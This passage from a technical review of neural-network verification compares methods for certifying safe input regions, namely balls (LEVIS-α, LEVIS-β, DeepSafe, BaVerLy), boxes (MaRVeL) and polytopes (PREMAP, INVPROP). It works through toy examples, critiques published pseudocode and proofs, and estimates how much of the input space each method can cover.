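The centre converges to (0.5, 1.5), where the radius is 0.5, the largest possible in this region.

Each round moves the centre only halfway to the middle, because the two points above and below c have the same x₁ as c. With n inputs, each round moves the centre 1/n of the remaining distance. For an image with 784 pixels, halving that distance would take about 540 rounds of 1,568 searches each, or roughly 850,000 searches. Chehade and colleagues recommend LEVIS-α for small, bounded regions and test it on a network with three inputs.

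### Slips in the pseudocode

The published pseudocode doesn't match the description of opposite pairs. It places b₂ at 90° to b₁ instead of opposite it, and no later step searches directly opposite b₁. The average then moves the centre towards b₁, the closest unsafe point.

From (0.3, 2), b₁ is (0, 2) and the other three points have x₁ = 0.3, so the new x₁ is 0.225. Each further round cuts x₁ by a quarter, and the radius shrinks towards zero. Another version of the paper places b₂ opposite b₁, and the radii grew in the experiments, so the mistake is probably in the pseudocode and not in the program that Chehade and colleagues ran.

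The stopping rule has a similar problem. The pseudocode copies the current radius into the variable for the old radius just before comparing the two, so they are always equal and the search stops after one round. It then returns the new centre with the previous centre's radius. Users of the algorithm need to recompute the radius at the final centre, because the old radius was certified only for the previous one.

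### Testing the convergence theorem

Chehade and colleagues state in their main text that, for any bounded safe region, LEVIS-α converges to a ball that touches the boundary in at least two places. In their appendix, they prove this only for convex regions and acknowledge that the centre can jump back and forth between two parts of a non-convex region joined by a narrow passage. They conjecture that this is rare and observe that the algorithm tends to get "caught" in small convex parts of the region.

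In a non-convex region, the new centre may not be safe. Suppose we start at (0.9, 0.9) in the small network and search along the axes. Both coordinates are below 1, so the searches to the right and upwards continue to the edge of D, at (3, 0.9) and (0.9, 3). The searches to the left and downwards end at (0, 0.9) and (0.9, 0). The average of the four points is (1.2, 1.2), which is adversarial. If we kept the radius of 0.1 from the previous centre, every point in the "verified" ball would be adversarial.

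The algorithm's own directions work better here. The nearest adversarial point is (1, 1), so the first pair lies on the diagonal and includes (0, 0). The sideways pair is (1.8, 0) and (0, 1.8). The average of the four points is (0.7, 0.7), the next centre is (0.6, 0.6), and the search converges to (0.5, 0.5) with the largest possible radius. It works because of the region's shape, and the algorithm does not guarantee that an average of boundary points will be safe.

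The proof for convex regions also has a doubtful step. It considers the chords that run through the centre along the axes, from one side of the region to the other. According to the proof, each round makes these chords more symmetric about the centre, so the ball must eventually touch the boundary at both ends of one of them.

In the triangle with corners (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3), symmetric chords do not have this effect. The horizontal chord through (1, 1) runs from (0, 1) to (2, 1) and the vertical chord from (1, 0) to (1, 2), so both are symmetric about (1, 1). But the largest l∞ ball centred there has radius 0.5 and touches the boundary only at (1.5, 1.5), while the largest in the triangle has radius 0.75. The chords miss this point of contact because it is a corner of the square ball, and the corners lie off the axes.

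The step does work for l1 balls. Such a ball is a diamond, which fits inside a convex region exactly when its corners do, and its corners lie on the axis chords. At (1, 1) the l1 radius is 1, the largest possible in the triangle. The proof uses the l1 distance between the two contact points, whereas Chehade and colleagues prefer l∞ for their searches.

This example tests the argument, not the algorithm, which chooses its own directions. From (1, 1), the nearest boundary point is (1.5, 1.5), so the algorithm would again search along the diagonal and at right angles to it. The other boundary points it would find are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the average of all four is (0.875, 0.875). Further rounds converge to (0.75, 0.75), the true Chebyshev centre. The theorem may therefore hold for some choices of distance and direction, but it needs a different proof.

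The theorem's claim that two contact points are almost opposite each other is false for l2 balls. A triangle is a counterexample. A disc inside it touches a side only where the radius is perpendicular to that side, so opposite contacts would require two parallel sides, which a triangle doesn't have. One contact could lie close to the point opposite the other only if the disc's radius were close to zero.

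### Two contacts do not make a ball the largest

A ball that touches the boundary in two places may still be much smaller than the largest. In the same triangle, the square [0, 0.5] × [0, 0.5] touches two sides, but its radius is 0.25, a third of the maximum. We can enlarge it by moving the centre away from the corner.

Contacts on opposite sides are stronger evidence, since the ball can't grow by moving towards either of them. But they don't rule out a larger ball elsewhere in a non-convex region. Suppose the bottom arm of the L were 2 wide and the left arm still 1 wide. The ball of radius 0.5 around (0.5, 2.5) would touch both sides of the left arm, but a ball of radius 1 would fit in the bottom arm.

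To prove that a ball is the largest, we would have to show that no other centre has a larger one. Starting LEVIS-α from several data points and keeping the largest ball may improve the result, but it cannot prove that no larger ball exists.

### Larger balls for the power-grid network

Chehade and colleagues ran LEVIS-α five times on their nine-node power-grid network. The radii it found were 3 to 9 times as large as the exact radius around the original centre and the lower bound from a Lipschitz constant. The comparison with the exact radius is more informative because it isolates the effect of moving the centre.

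The radius also levelled off, but this can happen when the ball touches only one edge of the safe region. In the triangle, a search along the axes settles at (1, 1), where the ball has radius 0.5 and touches one edge. The levelling off therefore doesn't establish that the ball touches two edges, though Chehade and colleagues take it as a sign that it does.

If the factor of 3 is relative to the exact fixed-centre radius of 16.24 MW, the new radius is about 49 MW. The cube's volume is then 27 times what it was, and the range of the training data fills at most about 1% of it.

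A ball this large must also contain demand patterns for which the network's answer is wrong. The generators' limits allow a total output of 120 to 400 MW, a range of 280 MW, but total demand varies by about 290 MW within a cube with a radius of 49 MW, wherever its centre is. The direct-current model ignores losses, so output must equal demand. For some patterns in the cube, the network therefore keeps every generator within its limits but sets total output too high or too low. The certificate does not cover this error, so an operator could not rely on every answer inside the ball.

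### What an off-centre ball tells us about a data point

Once the centre moves away from the data point, the ball's radius is no longer a safe radius for that point, and the ball may not even contain it. In the first LEVIS-α example, the search began at (0.3, 2) and ended with a ball of radius 0.5 around (0.5, 1.5). The starting point is about 0.54 from the new centre, so it lies outside the ball. The ball around (0.5, 2) has the same radius and contains the starting point, so moving the centre down from there excluded the data point without making the ball larger.

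If a data point x₀ does lie inside a ball of radius r around c, the ball guarantees it a radius of

r − ‖x₀ − c‖.

This can't exceed the robust radius of x₀, so a larger ball elsewhere never improves the guarantee in the most dangerous direction, but it can allow more movement in other directions. For example, the ball of radius 0.5 around (0.5, 0.9) contains (0.9, 0.9). From there, x₁ can fall by almost 0.9 but rise by less than 0.1.

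Whether moving the centre is useful depends on the application. A grid operator may want the widest safe range of loads, wherever its centre is. For an image classifier, the original photograph usually matters more, and a centre found by averaging adversarial images may not resemble anything the classifier will receive. Requiring ‖x₀ − c‖ < r would keep the data point inside the ball, but LEVIS-α has no such condition.

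### Choosing the radius and finding the nearest centre

Maragno and colleagues keep the ball close to the original input by reversing the problem. They fix the radius ρ and look for the nearest centre whose whole ball meets the requirement. Their method alternates between two problems:

- Find the centre nearest to x₀ that meets the requirement after every shift on a list. At first, the list contains only a shift of zero.
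- Find the shift of size at most ρ that gives the worst output around this centre. If the output violates the requirement, add the shift to the list and choose a new centre.

The second problem is the ordinary worst-case check. Suppose x₀ = (0.9, 0.9) and ρ = 0.5 in the small network. The first centre is x₀, and the worst shift is (0.5, 0.5), which gives the adversarial point (1.4, 1.4). The next centre must stay acceptable after this shift, so at least one of its coordinates must be at most 0.5. One of the nearest such centres is (0.5, 0.9), and no shift violates the requirement there. Maragno and colleagues count a margin of exactly zero as acceptable, so this ball may touch the boundary. It has the largest possible radius and contains x₀.

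For ReLU networks on a bounded domain, Maragno and colleagues show that the method finishes after a finite number of rounds, whether or not the safe region is convex. It stops when the worst violation is at most a chosen tolerance ε, so the final ball may contain points with a margin as low as −ε. If we require a margin of at least 2ε from the start, every point in the final ball has a margin of at least ε.

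The same method could also show that no ball of a given size exists. With ρ = 0.6, both coordinates of the centre must be at least 0.6 for the ball to fit inside D. After the centre is shifted by (0.6, 0.6), one of its coordinates must be at most 1, so that coordinate must be at most 0.4 before the shift. No centre satisfies both conditions, so no ball of radius 0.6 fits inside C. A binary search over ρ could therefore approach the largest radius from both sides, which LEVIS-α cannot do.

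The optimisation problem gets large because every shift on the list needs its own copy of the network, with its own on/off variables. A network with 100 ReLUs and a list of 20 shifts can need 2,000 of these variables, so the guarantee is realistic only for small networks or short lists.

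## How much of the space can many balls cover?

Even the largest ball can leave most of the safe region uncovered. In the small network with f = 1 − min(x₁, x₂), the largest l∞ ball that fits inside the L-shaped safe region C has radius 0.5. This ball is a square of area 1 and C has area 5, so the ball covers 20% of C.

Five such squares placed edge to edge cover all of C except their edges, which have no area. But we can only place them this way if we already know the shape of C. A search that instead starts at (0.5, 0.5) and puts each new centre on the surface of an earlier ball needs nine balls, because each new square overlaps an earlier one by half and adds only 0.5 to the covered area.

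The overlap does have some value. The point (1, 0.5) lies on the edge shared by two of the five squares. The squares are open balls, so neither contains the point, and the five-ball cover gives no guarantee for it even though its robust radius is 0.5. In the nine-ball cover, the same point is a centre with a verified radius of 0.5.

As before, distances are l∞ and balls must fit inside the domain D unless stated otherwise.

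### One ball per cluster of data

DeepSafe, from 2017, uses data to decide where the balls go. Gopinath and colleagues start with inputs whose correct labels are known and proceed in four steps:

1. They run k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts points into k clusters of nearby points, with k equal to the number of labels.
2. They split any cluster that contains more than one label, and repeat this until every cluster has a single label.
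3. They draw a ball around each cluster's average point, with a radius equal to the average distance of the cluster's members from that point. Members further out than average are left outside, because the true label is less certain there.
4. For each wrong label, they ask a verifier whether that label can score at least as high as the right one anywhere in the ball.

The fourth step can give a partial result. For example, the verifier may prove that a ball is safe against "strong right" but have no result yet for "weak right".

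For the collision-avoidance network, the method produced 7,100 clusters with more than one input and 146 with a single input. Gopinath and colleagues ranked them by density (the number of members divided by the radius) and ran the verifier for up to 12 hours on each of the 40 densest.

The verifier proved 18 clusters safe, found adversarial points in 6, and ran out of time on 12. It had proved 9 of those 12 safe for some labels and the other 3 for none. The paper doesn't give the result for the remaining four. The 18 safe clusters are about 0.25% of all 7,246, and the densest clusters are probably easier than most. Checking every cluster at 12 hours each would have taken up to ten years on one machine. Verifiers have become much faster since then. If each cluster took no longer than the 116 seconds allowed for a collision-avoidance problem in the 2026 contest, checking them all would take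 less than ten days.

The proved regions are also smaller than the clusters. Gopinath and colleagues formed the clusters with l2 distance, but their verifier didn't support l2, so they checked the l1 ball with the same radius. That ball lies inside the l2 ball, so the proof is valid for part of the l2 ball, but with five inputs that part is only about 5% of the volume.

On MNIST, the ten densest clusters all contained adversarial points. Of the 7,553 clusters, 3,029 held a single image. The average distance in such a cluster is zero, so it gives no ball.

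### Moving outward from ball to ball

LEVIS-β, the second algorithm from Chehade and colleagues, needs only one data point to start. It repeats this loop:

1. Take a centre c and find the nearest adversarial point. Its distance is the radius r.
2. If r is below a tolerance ε, discard c. Sample random points between c and the limits of the domain until one is safe, and start again from there.
3. Otherwise, save the ball and find the nearest adversarial point b̂ along a chosen direction.
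4. Move from c towards b̂ by 99% of r, to a point m just inside the ball's surface.
5. If m is outside the input limits, stop.
6. If a saved ball already contains m, move m halfway to b̂. Repeat until m is uncovered or within ε of b̂.
7. Use m as the next centre.

The new centre is always safe, because b̂ is the first adversarial point on the line from c. The published formula for step 4 uses the nearest adversarial point b instead of b̂, but the text makes clear that the step should follow the chosen direction. A step towards b would put m very close to an adversarial point.

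Step 6 always moves m at least once if r is large enough, since m starts inside the ball that the algorithm has just saved. The next centre can therefore be far from that ball. Suppose the search goes right from (0.5, 0.5) in the small network, where the edge of D is at (3, 0.5). The point m starts at (0.995, 0.5), which is already covered, and moves halfway to the edge, to about (2, 0.5). The ball there covers x₁ from about 1.5 to 2.5. The two balls now cover 40% of C, with a gap half a unit wide between them.

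At (2, 0.5), the nearest boundary points are directly above and below. If the search continues straight across from one of them, it reaches the other after a distance of 0.5, so m is only 0.005 from the boundary. With ε = 0.01, the next ball is too small to keep, so the algorithm samples a random point. The gap is filled only if a later centre lands in or near it.

The stopping rule in step 5 doesn't depend on coverage either. If balls must stay inside D, m never leaves D and the search needs another limit, such as a maximum number of balls. If balls may extend past D, the search can stop almost immediately. For example, the nearest adversarial point to (0.3, 0.2) is (1, 1), so the ball centered at (0.3, 0.2) has a radius of 0.8 and extends past the left and bottom edges of D. A step left or down then ends the search after one ball, with a coverage of 22%.

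An earlier version of LEVIS-β stopped at the first ball with a radius below ε, but a small ball only means that its centre is near the boundary. That version also set each new ball's radius to the distance from its centre to b̂, which is not necessarily the nearest adversarial point. In the small network, this would give the ball around (2, 0.5) a radius of 1, so it would contain adversarial points such as (2, 1.2). The later version avoids this by searching in all directions from every new centre.

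### Why most of the balls are small

Chehade and colleagues point out that the total volume grows as the search adds balls outside the existing ones. But the growth can keep slowing, as in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3). The largest square inside it covers half its area and leaves two smaller triangles of the same shape. The largest square in each of those again covers half, so each round of squares adds half as much area as the one before.

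| Squares | Coverage of the triangle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 7 | 87.5% |
| 127 | 99.2% |

After each round, more than half of the squares are the smallest size, and they lie along the sloping side. With more inputs, the first step covers a much smaller share of the shape. The largest cube in the three-dimensional version fills 22% of it, and the largest in the ten-dimensional version fills less than 0.04%.

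The balls that LEVIS-β found for the power-grid network show a similar pattern, with the small ones mostly near the boundary. Chehade and colleagues report these figures for 52 balls:

| Statistic | Radius |
|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.10 |
| Lower quartile | 0.16 |
| Median | 0.42 |
| Mean | 3.75 |
| Upper quartile | 2.46 |
| Maximum | 23.58 |

The network has three inputs, so a ball's volume is proportional to the cube of its radius, and the largest ball has about 177,000 times the volume of one with the median radius. Even if the smaller three quarters of the balls all had the upper-quartile radius of 2.46, together they would add only about 4% of the largest ball's volume. Giving the smaller half the median radius instead lowers this upper bound to 1.5%. Chehade and colleagues write that small balls dominate the union, which is true of their number but not their volume.

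The statistics also limit the balls' total volume, which is proportional to the sum of their cubed radii. That sum can't exceed the largest radius times the sum of the squared radii, and we can work out the sum of the squared radii from the mean and the reported variance of 45.25. The 52 balls together therefore have at most about 5.5 times the volume of the largest, even before we subtract any overlap.

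A single well-placed ball might cover more of C than the 52 balls together. If LEVIS-α reached a radius of about 49 MW on this grid, as the reported threefold increase suggests, its ball has almost nine times the volume of the largest LEVIS-β ball. If both results are for the same network and domain, the 52 balls can cover at most about 63% of C.

The paper gives no coverage figure. It reports the balls' radii and plots their centres, flattened to two dimensions. In one plot for MNIST, the centres form four groups that match the four search directions. This suggests that different directions lead to different places, but it doesn't show how much of C lies between them. The aim of capturing the whole safe space is therefore untested, although some methods based on boxes and polytopes measure their coverage. For a network with three inputs, coverage could be estimated with little compute by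 running the network on random inputs, keeping the safe ones and counting how many lie in at least one ball. With 10,000 safe points, the margin of error would be about one percentage point.

### Covering an image space

For MNIST, Chehade and colleagues found that most of the balls had a radius below 0.07. An l∞ ball of that radius spans 0.14 of each pixel's range from 0 to 1, so its share of the 784-dimensional pixel cube is 0.14⁷⁸⁴. Covering the cube would therefore take at least

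(1/0.14)⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10⁶⁶⁹ balls.

The exact number is even higher, because each axis needs a whole number of balls. Seven balls span only 0.98, so we need eight per axis, or 8ⁿ balls in total for n inputs.

| Inputs | Balls of radius 0.07 needed to cover the unit cube |
|---|---|
| 2 | 64 |
| 3 | 512 |
| 5 | 32,768 |
| 784 | about 10⁷⁰⁸ |

The safe region for one digit is only part of the cube, but even if it filled just one part in 10¹⁰⁰, covering it would still take at least 10⁵⁶⁹ balls. Larger balls don't solve the problem. A ball of radius 0.49 spans 98% of every pixel's range but fills only about one part in 7.6 million of the cube.

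### Covering only the likely inputs

Almost all of the pixel cube consists of images that look like noise, which a user may not need to cover. Images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels but vary in far fewer independent ways, and the number of these ways is their intrinsic dimension. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) puts this dimension at 8 to 11 for images of the digit 1. Seven of the eight estimators tested gave between 7.9 and 15.4, but the other gave 84.7. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) cites estimates of 7 to 13 for MNIST as a whole.

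At eight balls per dimension, 8 to 11 dimensions would need between 17 million and 8.6 billion balls. This estimate is rough because it treats the set of digits as a flat cube with sides of length 1, but a computer could handle that many balls, unlike 10⁷⁰⁸. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) gives theoretical support for the idea. It models each class as a low-dimensional surface, called a manifold, and proves that two learning methods are robust if the training samples are dense enough. The number of samples required grows with the manifold's dimension, not with the number of pixels.

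However, covering the likely images is easier than covering those images plus every small change to them, because the changes can go in any of the 784 pixel directions. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) shows that balls of radius ε around a fixed number of samples cover a share of the points within ε of the manifold that approaches zero as the number of dimensions outside the manifold grows.

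To see why, suppose the likely inputs lie on a straight line and we want to cover everything within ε of it. We place l2 balls of radius ε along the line, with their centres ε apart. The balls cover the whole line, but halfway between neighbouring centres they reach only 0.866ε to the side. With two input dimensions, they cover 87% of the width there. With 784, they cover 0.866⁷⁸³ of the cross-section there, or about 10⁻⁴⁹.

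If every likely input is within a distance δ of some centre, balls with a verified radius of δ + ε cover every change of up to ε to these inputs. The radius therefore has to be larger than the gaps between the centres and the inputs, and for MNIST it usually isn't. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, found that the two closest test images are 0.33 apart, so a ball of radius 0.07 around one test image contains no other.

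Balls around training images have the same problem. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) report that such balls cover 0% of the MNIST test images. They replaced the balls with regions defined by the states of the network's neurons. For the digit 1, they listed the neurons that were on, or off, for at least 99% of the training images. The region contains every input that puts all these neurons in the listed states, however far apart the inputs are. They proved that the network labels every input in this region as a 1, and the region contains 84% of the test images of that digit.

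| Agreement required to list a neuron | Test images of the digit 1 in the region |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1,124 of 1,135 |
| 99% | 959 of 1,135 |
| 95% | 456 of 1,135 |
| 90% | 126 of 1,135 |

Lowering the threshold adds neurons to the list, which shrinks the region. At 100%, the region contains almost all the test images but also some adversarial points. The proof succeeded for the 99% region, so it also holds for the two smaller regions inside it. The 84% is a share of the likely images, not of C's volume. A test image may lie close to the region's edge, so the result doesn't guarantee any particular radius around that image.

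Regions defined by neuron states can also cover more volume than balls. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the part of a two-dimensional slice of the collision-avoidance problem where the network advises a weak left turn. Balls around three reference points covered 4.23% of it, while a region defined by the neuron states those points share covered 10.61%. When they used the whole weak-left area to choose the neurons and then removed the unnecessary ones, coverage rose to 32.43%. However, three balls are very few, and using more would have narrowed the difference.

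Another option is to weight coverage by how likely each input is, as *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) does with verified boxes.

### Verifying balls in groups

If we need many balls, it helps to verify several at once. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen do this with a complete verifier called BaVerLy. Given a radius and a set of images with the same label, it decides for each image whether the ball of that radius around it is safe.

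BaVerLy runs the network on every image and groups images that put most neurons in the same on/off states. It processes each image's ball separately through the early layers, then analyses the whole group in one mixed-integer program. The program has an extra 0/1 variable for each ball, and exactly one of them must be 1. If the program has no solution, every ball in the group is safe. If it has one, the variable equal to 1 identifies a suspect ball. BaVerLy checks that ball on its own and continues with the others.

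BaVerLy has to combine the balls inside the network because the images are too far apart in the input space. In one test, a variant that enclosed each group in a single box in the input space proved at most 2 of about 100 balls safe in ten hours. The full method settled all 98 balls in 1.36 hours and proved 95 safe.

On sets of 100 images with the same label, BaVerLy was 2.3 times as fast on average as checking the balls one by one. In the best case it was 4.1 times as fast, cutting the run from about 24 hours to 6. On mixed sets of 100 images, where fewer balls are similar, it was 1.4 to 2.6 times as fast. The images came from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the largest network had 7,144 ReLUs.

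An older approach, shared certificates, stores intermediate results from training images and reuses them for new ones. According to Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, its best speed-up was 1.21 times, after hours of preparation. It also relies on an incomplete verifier, which on one network could prove only 56 balls safe, compared with 69 for BaVerLy.

BaVerLy saves time but doesn't make the balls larger. Its sets took about 5 hours each on average, so verifying one ball around each of the 60,000 MNIST training images would take about 125 days. If the radius were similar to those in the contest, none of these balls would contain a test image. LEVIS-β can't easily use this kind of grouping, because each new centre depends on the previous ball. Several searches could run in parallel, but BaVerLy would still need a single radius for all the balls in a set.

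### One ball or many?

| | One ball | Many balls |
|---|---|---|
| Solver calls | one search for a fixed centre, more if the centre moves | two searches for each ball that LEVIS-β saves |
| Storage for n inputs | n + 1 numbers | n + 1 numbers per ball |
| Test at run time | one distance | up to one distance per ball |
| Disconnected safe regions | reaches only one | can reach several |
| Explanation | one range per input | a list of ranges |

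For the power-grid network, 52 balls require about 104 searches and 208 stored numbers, and a computer can test a new demand pattern against all of them almost instantly. A million MNIST balls would take up about 3 gigabytes, and checking an image outside all of them might require a million distance calculations.

In some applications, a single input doesn't need the run-time test. A grid operator, for example, can run the network and see whether its outputs are within the generators' limits. Running an image classifier doesn't show whether its answer is correct, because the operator doesn't know the right label in advance. For the grid operator, verified balls are more useful when the input is uncertain, for example because tomorrow's demand is only a forecast. It is easy to check whether the whole forecast range fits inside one ball, but harder to check whether several balls together cover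 a range that doesn't fit inside any one of them.

Many balls have a clear advantage over a single ball when the safe region is in separate pieces. Suppose the corner square [0, 1] × [0, 1] of the small network were also unsafe. The two arms of the L would then be separate, and no single ball could include points from both. LEVIS-β couldn't step from one arm to the other either, since each step stops before the first adversarial point, so it would have to find the second arm by random sampling. This works well with two inputs, but in an image space random samples may almost never land in a small separate region.

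One l∞ ball is much easier to explain than 52. An operator can remember that the network's outputs stay within the limits as long as each load is within 16.24 MW of its usual value, but 52 such rules would be too many to remember. However, dropping the 39 smallest balls would lose at most 1.5% of the covered volume.

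## Do boxes and polytopes cover more than balls?

Boxes and polytopes usually cover more than the same number of balls, because they can fit the shape of the safe region C more closely. An l∞ ball is a box whose sides all have the same length, so an adversarial point close to the center in one direction limits the ball in every direction. A general box has a separate range for each input variable, so it can be narrow in that direction and wider in others.

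In the small network with f = 1 − min(x₁, x₂), the largest ball covers 20% of the L-shaped region C. The box with x₁ below 1 and x₂ from 0 to 3 fills the left arm, which is 60% of C. No safe box is larger, because at least one input has to stay below 1. A second box fills the bottom arm, and the two boxes cover all of C.

A box is harder to find than a ball. For a fixed centre, a ball has one unknown, its radius, which a binary search can find. A box over n inputs has 2n sides to place, and moving one side can limit how far the others can move.

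### Growing a box from its weakest points

In 2023, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, in *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization*, presented MaRVeL, a system that searches for a large safe box around a given input. An optimiser proposes a box, and a verifier checks it with a mixed-integer program. The optimiser tries to maximise

size of the box + λ × lowest margin in the box,

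where the size is the sum of the side lengths and λ balances the two terms.

To improve a box, the optimiser needs to know how the lowest margin would change if a side moved, and a mixed-integer program doesn't provide this directly. But when the verifier finds the lowest margin, it also finds the inputs where that margin occurs, which Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen call the weakest points. The network's gradient at these points shows in which directions the margin falls. MaRVeL uses it as follows:

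1. Start with a box that contains only the given input.
2. Find the weakest points of the current box.
3. If the lowest margin is positive, save the box. Then move each side a small step in the direction that improves the objective, keeping the given input inside.
4. If the lowest margin is not positive, go back to the last safe box and freeze the sides that let the adversarial points in.
5. Stop when every side is frozen or λ has become very small.

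A side also freezes when it reaches the edge of the domain D. MaRVeL gives size more weight by lowering λ whenever the box is unsafe or grows too slowly.

Suppose the search starts at (0.3, 0.6) in the small network. The margin there falls as x₁ rises but doesn't depend on x₂, so the box first grows to the left, up and down. Once those three sides reach the edge of D, MaRVeL lowers λ until the right side starts to advance. The right side stops just short of x₁ = 1, so the box fills almost all of the left arm. A search from (0.6, 0.3) would fill the bottom arm instead.

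The rule for freezing sides can greatly affect the area of the final box. Suppose the last safe box was [0, 0.99] × [0, 0.99] and the next one extends to 1.01 in both dimensions, so it contains an adversarial point at (1.01, 1.01). This point lies beyond two sides of the safe box, and freezing either one is enough to exclude it. The other side can then grow to 3, for an area of 2.97. If we freeze both, the area stays at 0.98.

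Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen prove that no side of the final box can move outwards if MaRVeL freezes as few sides as possible, takes small enough steps, uses an exact verifier and stops because every side is frozen. In practice, MaRVeL freezes every side that an adversarial point lies beyond. Adversarial points tend to cluster, so freezing fewer sides leads to many more failed boxes. With a one-hour limit, the rules that froze fewer sides produced boxes with average side lengths at most 80% as long as those from MaRVeL's usual rule.

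On a test network with two inputs, the average side length of MaRVeL's boxes was 93% of that of the best possible boxes, compared with at most 26% for two earlier methods. On larger networks for images and malware detection, the sides of MaRVeL's boxes were 5.1 times as long as those of the earlier methods, but MaRVeL took 19.9 times as long to run, averaging 34 minutes per box.

Much of that gain comes from the verifier. The earlier methods relied on linear bounds, and replacing these with the mixed-integer verifier made even balls 3.3 times as wide. A comparison with the largest balls from the same verifier is a better measure of what the box shape adds, and in that comparison MaRVeL's average side was 2.6 times as long.

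To save time, MaRVeL exactly encodes at most 200 neurons per layer and stops each mixed-integer program after 100 seconds. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen state that these limits don't affect soundness. For the time limit, this is true only if MaRVeL uses the solver's proved lower bound rather than the best point found so far.

Boxes with longer sides still cover very little of an image space. For one MNIST network, the average side was 0.196, compared with 0.073 for the balls. A box with a given average side has the most volume when all its sides are equal, so one averaging 0.196 fills at most 0.196⁷⁸⁴ of the pixel cube, or about 10⁻⁵⁵⁵. The individual ranges may be more useful than the volume, since they show how far each pixel can change. In the earlier methods' results, background pixels seemed able to vary the most, whereas MaRVeL's widest ranges were for some pixels of the pictured object.

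### Cutting out polytopes with linear bounds

PREMAP, the method of Zhang and colleagues, covers C with many polytopes instead of one box. It uses bound propagation to find a linear lower bound on the margin:

f(x) ≥ a·x + b for all x in a given subdomain.

Every point of the subdomain where the bound a·x + b is positive is safe. These points form a polytope, because the condition cuts the subdomain along a flat surface. The ordinary worst-case check uses only the bound's lowest value and returns "unknown" if that value isn't positive. PREMAP instead keeps whatever part of the subdomain the bound proves safe.

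On the whole domain of the small network, the second neuron's output is at least α(x₁ − x₂) for any α between 0 and 1. This gives

f ≥ 1 − (1 − α)x₁ − αx₂.

| α | Region proved safe | Coverage of C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x₁ < 1 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ < 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | x₁ + x₂ < 2 | 40% |
| 1 | x₂ < 1 | 60% |

The lowest value of the bound over D is −2 for every α, so the choice of α makes no difference to a worst-case check. PREMAP adjusts α to maximize the polytope's volume, which it estimates from random samples.

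A single polytope usually misses much of C, so PREMAP refines the result in a loop:

1. Compute a safe polytope for each subdomain, starting with the whole of D.
2. Use samples to estimate how much of C each polytope misses, and choose the subdomain with the largest gap.
3. Split this subdomain in two, either at the midpoint of one input's range or by whether one neuron is on or off, and compute a new polytope for each part.
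4. Repeat until the estimated coverage reaches a target, such as 90%.

For the small network, splitting on the second neuron gives two polytopes that together cover all of C. Where the neuron is on, f is exactly 1 − x₂, so the polytope contains all points with x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ < 1. Where it is off, f is exactly 1 − x₁, so the polytope contains all points with x₁ < x₂ and x₁ < 1. Each polytope has an area of 2.5.

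Splitting on an input works less well here. If we cut D at x₁ = 1.5, we keep the points with x₁ < 1 in the left part and those with x₂ < 1 in the right part, which cover 90% of C. Two more cuts along x₁ raise this to 97.5%. Midpoint cuts never fall exactly at 1, so part of C always remains uncovered.

In deeper networks, the boundary between a neuron's on and off states can bend. When it does, PREMAP separates the two parts along a flat surface that approximates the boundary. Zhang and colleagues recommend input splits for problems with few inputs. For problems with many, they recommend neuron splits, because there are too many ways to divide a high-dimensional box.

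PREMAP uses the samples only to guide the search and measure its progress. The linear bound proves that each polytope is safe, so we can stop PREMAP at any time and keep a valid under-approximation. But a reported coverage of 90% is an estimate based on the samples.

Zhang and colleagues tested PREMAP on a network with two inputs and 20 ReLUs that chooses one of four parking spaces. For each space, they looked for all positions where the network would choose it. An exact method took more than 50 minutes per space and returned 7 to 20 polytopes. PREMAP took just over a second and covered 92% to 96% of each region with three or four polytopes.

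PREMAP can also give more information when a worst-case check fails. If an assumed input set S contains adversarial points, PREMAP can still check whether, say, at least 90% of S is safe. It refines its polytopes until they cover 90% of S. If they still cover less after PREMAP has split every neuron that can switch, then less than 90% of S is safe.

### Inputs that certainly lie outside C

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVPROP, a method that encloses a preimage. For a direction v, it computes a number m such that v·x ≥ m for every input x in the preimage. This rules out every input with v·x < m, which is everything on one side of a flat surface. Repeating this for several directions gives a polytope that contains the whole preimage.

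The exact m is the minimum of v·x over the preimage, but any lower bound on that minimum is also valid. INVPROP computes such a bound by bound propagation, with the output requirement as an extra constraint. This constraint also narrows the possible values of neurons in earlier layers, so INVPROP passes over the network several times to tighten all the bounds. On a control problem, Kotha and colleagues obtained regions more than 2,500 times tighter than those of earlier work.

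For C in the small network, INVPROP could at best find the convex region x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4, which would prove that points such as (2.5, 2.5) lie outside C.

We can learn more here by enclosing the adversarial points instead. An adversarial point must satisfy 1 − x₁ + h ≤ 0, where h is the second neuron's output. Since h is at least 0, x₁ must be at least 1. Since h is also at least x₁ − x₂, x₂ must be at least 1 too. These two limits enclose the adversarial square exactly, so the rest of D is C. This works because the adversarial set is convex. If it weren't, one convex region around it would also include safe points, and INVPROP would have to split the domain to exclude them.

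Kotha and colleagues gave a classifier an extra output for labelling inputs as unfamiliar. They then found an outer region containing every input on which an ordinary label scores at least as high as this output, so the classifier labels every input outside the region as unfamiliar.

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) also approximates the same region from inside, to prove that the classifier treats some inputs as familiar. The inner approximation has about 90% of the true region's volume and the outer one about 110%, so the undecided inputs between them take up about a fifth of the true region's volume. Computing both took less than ten seconds.

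### Patches on images

Björklund and colleagues extended PREMAP to convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, in a method called PREMAP2. These networks have many neurons that can switch, and the one they tested on traffic signs has 28,800 in its first layer alone. PREMAP gives priority to neurons that divide the samples evenly, while PREMAP2 gives priority to those with the loosest linear bounds, because fixing their states improves the result more. PREMAP2 also draws new samples when a subdomain has too few left.

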